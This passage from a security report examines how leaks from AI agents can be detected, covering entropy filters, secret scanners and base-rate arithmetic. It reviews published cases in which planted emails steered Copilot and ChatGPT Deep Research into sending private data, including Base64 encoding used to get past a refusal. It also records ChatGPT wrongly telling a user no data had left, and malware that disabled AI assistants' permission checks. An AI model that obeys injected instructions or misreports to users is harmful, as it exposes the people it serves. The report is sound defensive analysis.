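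The defender would also have to know every channel through which data could leave. Paxson and colleagues could concentrate on three sequences because the organisation's own DNS server discards or standardises most other parts of a query. An agent may have dozens of tools, and a malicious tool can send data without a further call. Checking each call separately also doesn't limit the total leaked across calls, so *The Framing Gap* (2026), which tested a filter on an agent's outgoing actions, treats a secret split across several calls as an open problem. Some leakage will always remain, because an agent can convey one bit by choosing whether to send a message. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* therefore aims to reduce and measure the capacity for leaks, not to prove that there are none.

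Discounting expected content would require a record of what the agent had received. With that record, an identifier that a server issued and the agent sent back, like a cookie in a web request, would add almost nothing to the estimate of what could have leaked. Paxson and colleagues considered a similar approach for DNS, which would ignore names that a computer had received in web pages or emails, but they thought it infeasible because it would require extensive monitoring of every computer. An agent's inputs may be easier to record, since they pass through the software that runs it, but many current systems don't keep complete logs.

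Another approach starts from the sensitive data an agent has read. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, a system from Amazon for running agents, outline a design that labels data by kind, such as payroll, and counts how many bytes of each kind have reached an agent. It relies on a theorem called the data-processing inequality:

```
information about payroll in the output
    ≤  information about payroll in the agent's state
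    ≤  bytes of payroll data the agent has read
```

An agent that has read 2 kB of payroll data can't leak more than 2 kB of it, even if it sends gigabytes of other material. The defender has to label the data correctly and count every way it can reach the agent, including messages from other agents. Eisenach and colleagues have not implemented this part of the design.

For a 32-byte key, this limit is the whole key. The current version of L3M protects some secrets more directly, by separating the ability to read private data from the ability to send anything. If a step in an isolated container can read private source code, neither that step nor any later step in the same plan has network access.

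## False alarms in deployed filters and secret scanners

On 6 November 2021, people in China began reporting that their tools for getting around internet censorship had stopped working. The cause was a new filter in the Great Firewall, China's system for censoring connections to other countries. The filter tested live traffic for randomness nationwide and blocked connections whose first packet looked random.

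In *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (2023), Wu, Sippe and colleagues worked out the firewall's blocking rules by sending specially designed packets from computers in China to servers in the United States and recording which connections it cut off.

### Counting bits instead of measuring entropy

The filter counted how many of the packet's bits were ones. A byte has eight bits, so random data averages four ones per byte. The filter treated a packet as possibly encrypted if it averaged between 3.4 and 4.6 ones per byte.

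This count needs very little data. For 50 random bytes, the average has a standard deviation of 0.2, so about 99.7% of such packets fall within the range. Even a 32-byte key falls within it about 98.5% of the time.

But a lot of data that isn't random also falls within the range. Wu and colleagues sent packets that each repeated a single byte 100 times. The packets' measured entropy was zero, yet the firewall blocked 40 of the 256 possible patterns, all with exactly four 1 bits per byte. The note to Maria averages 3.65 1 bits per byte, so it would also count as random.

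The firewall therefore relied on exemptions to let normal traffic through. It allowed a connection if the first packet met any of these conditions:

- It began with at least six printable characters, meaning unaccented letters, digits, spaces and common punctuation.
- More than half of it was printable.
- It contained more than 20 printable characters in a row.
- It began like a TLS connection or an ordinary web request.

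These rules don't recognise every kind of readable text. When Wu and colleagues sent short strings of Chinese characters in two common encodings, the firewall blocked all of them. A defender whose definition of "readable" is based on English should therefore test it on the languages that staff and customers write in.

Tool calls are text, so the same exemptions would let nearly all of them through, including those carrying encrypted files in Base64, unless the gateway decoded the Base64 first.

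### How much normal traffic the rules would block

Wu and colleagues estimated the false positive rate by applying the rules to 1.7 billion connections on the University of Colorado Boulder's network between July and September 2022. The rules would have blocked 9.7 million connections, or about 0.6%.

The researchers expected hardly anyone at an American university to be using censorship-circumvention tools, so they counted the flagged connections as false positives. The first six bytes of those connections support this. Encrypted connections would nearly all begin differently, but 5% of the flagged ones began with the same six bytes. One more exemption would have removed that 5%.

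The estimate also depends on whether the researchers inferred the rules correctly. They took 442,928 different openings from the connections that their rules would block, added random data and sent them through the real firewall. The firewall blocked all but one, from which the researchers discovered another exemption for TLS.

Jackson Sippe, one of the researchers, told Software Engineering Daily in 2025 that most of the affected university traffic came from file-sharing programs. The censors may not have minded blocking that traffic, so the false positive rate by their own standard could have been lower than 0.6%.

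The censors also limited the damage by applying the filter to only part of the traffic. In a scan of 5.5 million internet addresses, 98% were unaffected. Many of the affected addresses belonged to companies that rent out servers, which people often use to run circumvention tools. Focusing the filter on these addresses made each block more likely to be correct.

Even at those addresses, the firewall blocked only about 26% of the connections that matched its rules, apparently at random. Random sampling reduces false alarms and correct detections by the same proportion, so it doesn't make an alarm more reliable. Sampling worked for the censors because circumvention tools connect repeatedly, and one block stopped further connections to the same server for up to three minutes. A thief may need only one tool call to send a key, so a gateway that checked a quarter of calls at random would miss about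 three-quarters of such thefts.

Modest changes to the traffic evaded the filter, and changes developers introduced in January 2022 were still working in February 2023. In follow-up tests, Wu and colleagues found the filter still active on 7 March 2023 but inactive by 15 March. Sippe said in the 2025 interview that continuing measurements had found no sign of its return. It is unknown why the filter stopped, although Sippe speculated that it may have used too much computing power.

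### What a 0.6% false positive rate means

A rate of 0.6% sounds low, but it would overwhelm an organisation that used it on every tool call. Suppose its agents make one million calls a day, ten of which leak data, and a test catches all ten:

```
false alarms  =  999,990 × 0.006       ≈  6,000 a day
precision     =  10 / (10 + 6,000)     ≈  0.17%
```

Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is close to 0.2% here, or one real leak for every 600 false alarms. If each alarm took an analyst two minutes to check, checking them all would take 200 hours a day.

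For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.001%, or one call in 100,000. A higher detection rate wouldn't help, because the test already catches every leak. The university figure comes from network connections, so the rate for tool calls could be much higher or lower.

Wails, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *On Precisely Detecting Censorship Circumvention in Real-World Networks*, give a formula for precision at any base rate:

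```
precision  =  TPR / (TPR + λ × FPR)
```

TPR is the share of bad items the test detects, FPR is the false positive rate, and λ is the number of harmless items for each bad one. In the tool-call example, λ is 99,999.

Wails and colleagues re-examined the decision trees that Wang and colleagues had built to detect disguised connections. They recorded statistics on 54 million ordinary connections from a university's wireless network over two weeks in 2022, and generated their own circumvention traffic on the same network. A tree that used only entropy detected 98% of the disguised connections, as in the original study, but it also flagged 6% of the ordinary ones, compared with 0.3% originally. Wails and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of ordinary traffic in their data.

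The rate was higher still for unusual services. The tree flagged 19% of connections to ports outside the 1,000 most common. (A port number usually indicates the kind of service.) A gateway could have the same trouble with rarely used tools, because it would have few examples of normal calls to learn from.

A decision tree that also used packet sizes had a false positive rate of 3%. Its precision was 97% when disguised and ordinary connections were equally common, but fell to 3% when there were 1,000 ordinary connections for every disguised one.

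Wails and colleagues then tuned the detector by hand to one circumvention tool. This greatly reduced false alarms, but detection fell from 98% to 47%, and a small change to the tool's traffic reduced it to zero. A neural network that examined packet sizes and directions had nearly perfect detection and a false positive rate of 0.29%. Even so, if ordinary traffic outnumbered circumvention traffic 1,000 to one, only 26% of its alarms would be correct.

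### Judging destinations instead of single connections

The researchers got much better results by combining the network's classifications of many connections to the same server. Their method counts how many connections the server receives and how many of them the network flags. Once it has counted enough connections, it labels the server as a circumvention server if the flagged share is at least halfway between the network's false positive rate and its detection rate.

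The number of connections required is:

```
n  =  ln(4 / α²) / (TPR − FPR)²
```

Wails and colleagues set α, the acceptable chance of a wrong decision about a server, to one in a million. In preliminary tests, the network detected 96% of disguised connections and flagged 0.05% of ordinary ones, so the formula required 32 connections.

Deciding after a single connection would have mislabelled more than 1,000 servers. After about 30 connections, the average number of mistakes fell below one, and the method still identified all 15 of the researchers' own circumvention servers. It needs at most 14 bits of memory for each destination.

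A gateway could combine evidence about each recipient of tool calls in the same way, but a weaker test would need many more calls. If a test detected half of the leaks and flagged 20% of harmless calls, the formula would require 323 calls to each recipient. A thief could send thousands of keys in that time. Wails and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot classify servers with too few connections. This limit matters far more to someone protecting a single key than to a censor looking for busy proxies.

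The formula also assumes that the test's mistakes are independent. Combining evidence across calls removes false alarms that occur by chance, because a harmless destination won't keep triggering them, but it doesn't remove systematic ones. If a legitimate tool requires a random session identifier in every call, an entropy test may flag every call, and more calls will only make the wrong decision look more certain. The antivirus services in the DNS studies caused systematic false alarms like these.

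### Entropy thresholds in secret scanners

Much of the evidence on how detectors handle keys and identifiers comes from secret scanners, which search source code for passwords, access keys and other credentials that developers left there by mistake. Gateways such as Pipelock apply similar rules to outgoing data. A typical scanner has patterns for well-known key formats and uses entropy to judge strings that fit only a general pattern.

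Some scanners set separate entropy thresholds for different alphabets. The open-source program detect-secrets defaults to 3.0 bits per character for hexadecimal and 4.5 for Base64. Random 32-character strings average 3.61 in hexadecimal and 4.56 in Base64, so the hexadecimal threshold leaves a comfortable margin, but the Base64 threshold would miss many keys of that length.

Gitleaks, another popular scanner, uses a single threshold of 3.5 for keys without a known format. Its creator, Zachary Rice, tested that threshold in *Rare Not Random* on CredData, a collection of labelled strings from real code. It flagged 70.4% of the real secrets, but only 21.1% of the strings it flagged were real. The rest, about 28,000, were false alarms.

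Many of the missed secrets were short. The password `mcjrx4`, for example, scored only 2.58. One hexadecimal key scored about 3.1, which would exceed a threshold of 3.0 but not 3.5.

Rice proposes replacing entropy with "token efficiency", the average number of characters per token when a language model's tokenizer splits a string. Tokenizers keep common words whole and break unfamiliar strings into small pieces. The name "lookingatcomputer" has 17 characters and becomes three tokens, for a score of 5.7. The password above becomes four tokens and scores 1.5. The filter treats any string that scores below 2.5 as a possible secret.

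This is a kind of compression test, but it works better on short strings. A tokenizer already has a vocabulary built from a large amount of text, so it can recognise a familiar word the first time it appears.

Rice also tried a filter that discards strings with more than one ordinary word of at least four letters:

| Filter | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 21.1% | 70.4% |
| Token efficiency | 57.3% | 98.6% |
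| Entropy and word filter | 76.6% | 67.1% |
| Token efficiency and word filter | 80.4% | 95.8% |

Adding the word filter to entropy improved precision more than replacing entropy with token efficiency did. But entropy still missed about a third of the secrets, and the filter couldn't recover them because it can only remove candidates. Token efficiency can also miss weak passwords such as "password123", which look like normal text.

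The results are promising but may be too favourable, because Rice chose the cutoff of 2.5 after looking at the same data. AppSec Santa notes that the comparison isn't an independent test. Rice has since built the method into a successor to Gitleaks, described in Help Net Security's *Betterleaks*. On CredData, the complete scanner reached 91% precision and 87% recall. With entropy in place of token efficiency, it reached 89% and 69%, so the main benefit of token efficiency was fewer missed secrets.

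The scanner's 91% precision depends on how common secrets are. They made up about 22% of the labelled strings in that test, and the scanner flagged 2.4% of the harmless ones. If only one candidate in 1,000 were a secret, the same error rates would give a precision below 4%. Token efficiency also can't distinguish a random identifier from a key, because both break into many short tokens.

### How nine scanners compare

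*How Bad Can It Git?* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019) was the first large study of secrets leaked on GitHub. A 2019 blog summary with the same title reports that nearly six months of searching produced 4.4 million candidate files, of which about 307,000 contained just over 400,000 secrets. To remove false positives, Meli and colleagues discarded strings that had very low entropy or contained dictionary words of five or more letters or simple patterns such as repeated characters. They used entropy to reject obvious fakes, which is easier than picking out secrets among other random strings.

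Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, ran nine scanners on 818 public code collections from GitHub. Researchers had already labelled 97,479 candidate strings in them by hand and found 15,084 real secrets, many of them copies. The table gives precision calculated from the published counts, and the share of different secrets that each scanner found at least once:

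| Scanner | Alerts | Precision | Different secrets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's own scanner | 1,721 | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% |
| "Commercial X" | 86,607 | 25% | 48% |
| ggshield | 167,046 | 19% | 46% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 52% |
| git-secrets | 94,491 | 5% | 21% |
| Repo-supervisor | 181,310 | 2% | 17% |
| Whispers | 416,516 | 0.6% | 38% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | 0.3% | 67% |

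No scanner combined few false alarms with few missed secrets. Three out of four alerts from GitHub's scanner were correct, but it missed nearly two-thirds of the secrets. (This is based on the 36% recall in the study's table; the text gives 6%.) SpectralOps found two-thirds of the secrets but raised about 320 false alarms for each correct alert.

The true precision may be somewhat higher. Basak and colleagues counted an alert as false if it didn't match a secret in the labelled collection, whose builders had found candidates with a fixed set of 761 patterns. An alert for a real secret outside those patterns would therefore have counted as a false positive.

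Precision can also vary greatly between settings. *SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026) tested nine scanners on code and data that 56 web applications sent to browsers. TruffleHog had 90% precision and 36% recall in that test, compared with 6% precision in the earlier study by Basak and colleagues. Basak and colleagues used an older version with its entropy checks switched on, and the two studies searched very different material.

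### What the scanners flag by mistake

Random-looking strings that aren't secrets cause many of the false alarms. In the collection that Basak and colleagues used, 66,690 candidates were random strings or harmless identifiers. More than 99% of these were not secrets, and they made up about 80% of all false candidates.

Hashes are a common cause of false alarms. A hash is a fixed-length string that software calculates from a file or other data, often to check whether the data has changed. Git, the system most developers use to track changes to code, labels every saved version with a hash of 40 hexadecimal digits. Basak and colleagues found many of these labels among the false alarms. An access key of 40 hexadecimal digits would have the same length, alphabet and typical entropy as one of these labels.

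Unique identifiers also cause false alarms. In Gorijala's test, the scanner SecretFinder produced 1,402 false alarms and 63 correct ones, a precision of 4.3%. Its general patterns matched standard random identifiers such as UUIDs, along with the hashes and Base64 strings that web-development software puts into finished pages. The conversation identifier in the call to Maria is a UUID.

Signed web addresses are harder to classify. They contain a random-looking signature that lets anyone who has the address open a file, usually for a limited time. The signature looks equally random whether an agent sends the address to a customer for a good reason or gives away the file by sending it to a stranger.

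Test keys and placeholders cause false alarms because they look like real keys. One pattern for keys from the payment company Stripe also matched a dummy key with the right prefix followed by a row of ones. Another scanner flagged names such as "testkey" because they ended in "key". An entropy check would filter out the dummy key, but a randomly generated test key can look exactly like a live one.

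Entropy can also fail to distinguish readable text from random-looking strings. Basak and colleagues compared a 47-character random-looking string with the phrase "ThisIsAReallyLongString". Both score about 4.1 bits per character. The phrase scores that high because it is short and repeats few letters.

### Using known formats

Many companies start their keys with a fixed prefix and give them a standard length, so a scanner can look for the exact format. GitHub's scanner and Gitleaks use such patterns, and they had the highest precision in the comparison by Basak and colleagues. But a scanner with no pattern for a company's keys will usually miss them. Basak and colleagues found that missing and outdated rules were a major cause of overlooked secrets.

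In Gorijala's test, the two strictest scanners, Nuclei and Cariddi, produced no false alarms but found only 3.5% and 1% of the 198 target values, respectively.

Gorijala's own scanner, SecretSifter, found 80% with 87% precision. It checks the name next to each string, ignores more than 90 names that usually indicate harmless data, and skips material from 30 common content providers. But Gorijala developed it in the same organisation that supplied the test data and already knew which kinds of key were common there. With six extra rules for those keys, the best of four other scanners did about as well as SecretSifter on unencrypted values. Rules for an organisation's own key formats may therefore matter more than the choice of scanner.

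A scanner that has the correct format for a key can still miss it because of the characters around it. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) placed generated keys in different surrounding text. Gitleaks recognised nine of the ten key types, but it missed every key of six of those types when certain common punctuation marks followed the key, as they often do in web addresses. Mishra's own scanner missed about one in 64 keys for the email service SendGrid because of the key's last character.

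The scanner's general entropy rule served as a backup when the same fault affected Google Cloud keys, still raising an alarm but with a lower severity rating. The rule caused false alarms on artificial test data with many harmless Base64 strings, but it caused only one of the scanner's ten false alarms on 292,527 lines of real code from four projects.

### Using context and validity checks

A scanner can use context to tell real secrets from other strings that look the same. It can check the name of a field, the type of file, or what the program does with a value. The simplest approach is to skip places where false alarms are common, but the scanner then misses any real secrets there. ggshield ignored web pages for this reason, and those files contained 1,337 of the 15,084 real secrets in the benchmark, or about 9%.

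TruffleHog looks for related information near a key. Mishra found that it never reported an Amazon access key on its own, but always did when the matching secret key was in the same file. This avoids false alarms on isolated strings that only resemble a key. However, a gateway that applied this rule to each call separately would miss a pair of keys sent in two different calls.

Following a value through a program can work much better. *AssetHarvester* (2024) looks for passwords that a program passes to the software that connects it to a database. It reached 92% precision and 90% recall without using entropy, while nine other scanners all had precision below 50% and recall below 41% on the same task. The researchers found that some of those scanners had rejected real secrets for scoring too low on entropy. But the method needs the program's source code, and a gateway receives only the finished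 call.

Recent work uses language models to read the text around a suspected secret. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) converts each string and its context into numbers that a classifier can use. *Argus* (2025) first rejects readable strings, placeholders and keys in the wrong format, then asks a language model to judge the remaining candidates from the nearby code. This second step is needed because some example keys look just like real ones and can be identified only from the code around them.

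A validity check is the most direct way to recognise a test key or an expired one. The scanner sends a request to the service that issued the key to test whether the key still works. Betterleaks supports such checks, and Basak and colleagues recommend that scanner developers work with the issuing companies to improve them. The scanner must know which service to contact and be able to reach it, so the checks may not cover passwords for internal systems. Discarding every key that fails could also hide a real leak if the service is temporarily unavailable.

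A tool call that contains a valid key may still be legitimate, because an agent often has to send a key to use a service. A Stripe key sent to Stripe is probably normal, but the same key in an email to an unknown address is a serious warning. The gateway has to check the recipient as well as the key to tell these cases apart.

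## Reported leaks through AI agents

Since 2025, security companies have published detailed accounts of data leaking through AI agents. Most describe demonstrations, in which researchers attacked a product to show that data could be stolen and told the vendor before publishing. At least two incidents were real attacks on users. None of the accounts includes an entropy, compression or distributional test of the data, so the assessments below of what such tests could have measured are judgements.

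### Demonstrations by researchers

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using the company's emails, files and chats. Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal this material by sending the employee an email. If Copilot later retrieved the email while answering a question, instructions in the email could make it put sensitive information into the web address of an image. The employee's browser would then request the image automatically, sending the information in plain text as part of the address. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak and called it "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open a link or approve anything.

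The EchoLeak attack could reach anything Copilot had loaded for the conversation, including earlier messages and retrieved documents, according to Ravia's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025). Copilot's web page could load images only from approved domains, but one approved Microsoft service forwarded the request to the attacker's server. Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and knew of no attacks on customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

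Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that gathers information for a report. When a user asked it to go through their Gmail inbox, a planted email made it find an employee's name and address in another message and send them, encoded in Base64, to the attacker in a single web request. ChatGPT had refused to put the details into a web address in readable form, but the encoded version got through in every repeated test. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer had no traffic to inspect. Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

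OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address it had been given. Radware's *ZombieAgent* showed that an attacker could still steal data by spreading it over many requests, with one character in each. Radware reported this in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in December.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) demonstrated a leak from ChatGPT through DNS. ChatGPT can run Python code in an isolated container, which OpenAI had designed to have no direct internet access, but the container could still look up domain names. In the demonstration, a user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms to a customised version of ChatGPT that acted as a doctor. The container then sent the patient's identity and the model's medical assessment to an outside server, encoded in DNS lookups. When the user asked whether the data had gone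 anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reported weaknesses that exposed customer records through DNS. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three new methods of attacking Copilot.

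### Attacks on real users

On 26 August 2025, attackers used a stolen Nx publishing token to release malicious versions of Nx on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. Nx is a set of tools for building software that developers install about six million times a week. The malicious versions stayed available for four hours according to the company's account (Strumpflohner, *S1ngularity*), and for just over five hours according to Kurmi (2025, *s1ngularity*).

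The malicious code searched developers' computers for access keys, cryptocurrency wallets and other secrets. It encoded what it found in Base64 two or three times, then uploaded it to new public repositories in the victims' own GitHub accounts. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) reports more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens, dozens of working cloud and npm credentials, and about 20,000 leaked files. The repositories were public for about eight hours before GitHub disabled them the next morning.

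To help with the search, the malicious code started AI coding assistants already on the computer, switched off their permission checks and told them to look for valuable files. Wiz saw this succeed in hundreds of cases, although the AI providers' safeguards sometimes stopped it. An ordinary script uploaded the stolen data, so it didn't have to pass through the assistants' tool calls.

Nx recognised the packages as fake because they lacked a provenance signature, which records the build system that produced a package. Nobody had to examine the stolen data to discover the attack. But npm still let people install unsigned packages.

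The second attack used an agent's tool directly. An unofficial package called postmark-mcp let agents send email through the service Postmark. It worked normally for 15 versions, until its developer added a line that secretly copied every email to an outside address. The security company Koi discovered the copying after its software flagged a change in the package's behaviour. Postmark confirmed that the package had stolen emails and denied any involvement.

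Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were going to the attacker, but this is a guess. It starts from 1,500 downloads a week and assumes that 20% of them represent organisations actively using the tool and that each sends 10 to 50 emails a day. One organisation can download a package many times, so the true number could be much lower. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch. Installed copies kept working, so users had to remove the tool themselves and replace any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

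### What a randomness test could have measured

The last column of this table is a judgement based on how the data travelled:

| Case | Type | Form of the data | What a test could have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Demonstration | Plain text in an image address | Very little, since the text was readable |
| ShadowLeak | Demonstration | Base64 in one web address | Entropy, but with a narrow margin |
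| ZombieAgent | Demonstration | One character per request | Nothing in a single request; the pattern of requests to one destination |
| ChatGPT container | Demonstration | Encoded pieces in DNS lookups | Entropy, compressed size and distribution, for all lookups of one domain |
| Nx | Real theft | Files in repeated Base64 | All three, but only to recognise encoded data |
| postmark-mcp | Real theft | Plain emails | Nothing |

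The invented record "Maria Lopez, 12 Mill Lane, Leeds" roughly illustrates the margin in the ShadowLeak case. It has 32 characters and a measured entropy of 3.84 bits per character. Its Base64 encoding has 44 characters and an entropy of 4.48. The rule in *Silent Egress*, which blocks values above 4.0, would block the encoded record but not the plain one. The default Base64 threshold in detect-secrets is 4.5, so it would flag neither. A harmless random identifier of 44 Base64 characters averages about 4.9, so it would look more suspicious on this measure than the encoded record.

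Decoding the string would help more than changing the threshold, because it produces a readable name and address that data-loss prevention software can recognise. In this case, only OpenAI could have decoded it.

The DNS case best matches the published detectors. A 100-word medical summary has about 600 characters. The length-counting method of Ozery and colleagues raised an alarm at about 84 characters in two minutes, so it would probably have caught the summary if it left all at once. The summary would fit well within the 4 kB daily limit that Paxson and colleagues used. False alarms would probably be rarer in the container than on an office network, because isolated code has little reason to look up unfamiliar domains.

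The files uploaded in the Nx attack were long enough for most of the tests. Encoding a file in Base64 three times makes it about 2.4 times as long without adding information, so a compressor could shrink it considerably. But developers upload encoded and compressed files to GitHub for many legitimate reasons. An analyst would learn more from seeing a new public repository suddenly appear, or from decoding the file and finding access keys inside.

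No test of the agent's calls could have exposed postmark-mcp, because the tool added the hidden recipient after it received each call. In Cachin's terms, the relative entropy between calls to an honest version and calls to the malicious one is zero. The stolen copy also had the same text as the legitimate email. The sign of the leak was the extra recipient, which Koi advises users to look for in their email logs.

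### How the fixes compare with inspecting content

The fixes that OpenAI and Nx have described limit where an agent can send data, what it can open or who can use its permissions. These fixes do not depend on how random the data looks.

The simplest approach is to limit which destinations an agent can contact. Radware found no restriction on the web addresses that Deep Research could open, and a list of approved sites would have blocked a request to an unfamiliar server. In the *Silent Egress* experiment, such a list stopped every attempt. But the EchoLeak request went to an approved Microsoft service, and the Nx attackers used GitHub, which many software companies have to allow. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) adds that trusted websites can redirect a request elsewhere. Strict lists also cause many warnings, which may teach people to dismiss them unread.

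OpenAI checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation. ChatGPT can open an address automatically only if an independent web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already recorded it on the public web. Otherwise, the system prompts the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

This check would have stopped the ShadowLeak request, because a public index would not contain an address made from one employee's private details. It would work just as well if the details were in plain text, which an entropy test is unlikely to flag. It also lets through public addresses that contain long random identifiers, a common cause of false alarms in entropy tests. Its false alarms are likely to come from private links, such as a signed address that lets one customer open a file. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the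 warning appears. OpenAI also limits its guarantee to data that leaks through the address itself, so a customer list in the body of an email needs a different control.

Narrower permissions reduce the damage when an attack succeeds. Nx stopped using long-lived publishing tokens and now requires a person to approve each release with two-factor authentication. It also stopped outside contributors from running its automated build jobs without approval. Before the attack, those jobs could change the company's code by default, a setting GitHub had already tightened for new projects. Strumpflohner also advises developers to keep fewer secrets on their computers, so that a malicious package would have less to steal.

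Aim Security's *EchoLeak* notes that organisations can stop Copilot from reading outside emails or use data-loss prevention labels. The company's published advice is inconsistent, however, because Ravia wrote that, as far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Excluding outside emails would at least close the route used in the demonstration, but Copilot could then no longer answer questions about a supplier's message.

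Another approach tracks where data came from. In a separate post on prompt injection, OpenAI describes a check for information that the agent learned in a conversation and is about to send to a third party. ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. Ravia argues that the clearest warning sign in EchoLeak was an outside email directing Copilot to internal data. A system that records the source of each instruction and document could detect this whether or not the data looked random. The record would have to stay accurate when the agent summarises or encodes what it has read, which is much harder than calculating an entropy score.

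Nx now uses provenance in a different sense, checking that its packages came from its own build system. Similar checks could help an organisation notice a fake email tool before an agent uses it. They would not have stopped the Deep Research leak, because Deep Research was a genuine product following instructions in a malicious email.

Content inspection still matters when the destination and the permissions are legitimate. An agent allowed to email customers can send one customer's records to another, using a genuine tool and an approved address.

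### What incident reports leave out

Public reports cover only thefts that someone noticed, so they don't show that most thieves send plain text or simple Base64. Both real attacks left public evidence. Anyone could download the postmark-mcp package and read its code, and the Nx attackers put the stolen files in public repositories. A small leak through a private email account would leave no such evidence for outside researchers to find.

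Demonstrations give a biased picture too, because researchers publish the version that worked. Radware describes several failed attempts before it reached a 100% success rate. That figure applies to the final version of one attack on one product before the fix, so it doesn't estimate how often an attacker would succeed. Researchers also have little reason to hide the data well if no detector is in place, so these cases can't show how a randomness test would perform against someone who expected one.

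The absence of known victims does not prove that no attack took place. Ravia repeats Microsoft's assurance that EchoLeak affected no customers, but does not explain how Microsoft checked. Customers could not check the ShadowLeak traffic themselves.

Flaws that vendors find first may never become public. OpenAI had identified the DNS problem before Check Point Research reported it, and without that report outsiders might not have learned about it. A rise in disclosures could reflect more attacks, more researchers looking for flaws, or more willingness to publish.

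Most of the researchers work for companies that sell security products, and several of their reports advertise one. OpenAI's fixes and Postmark's statement support the main technical findings, but claims about the scale of the danger, such as Koi's estimate of how many emails were stolen, deserve more caution.

The published cases also don't include a count of the harmless calls that the same agents made, so they can't provide a base rate or a false positive rate.
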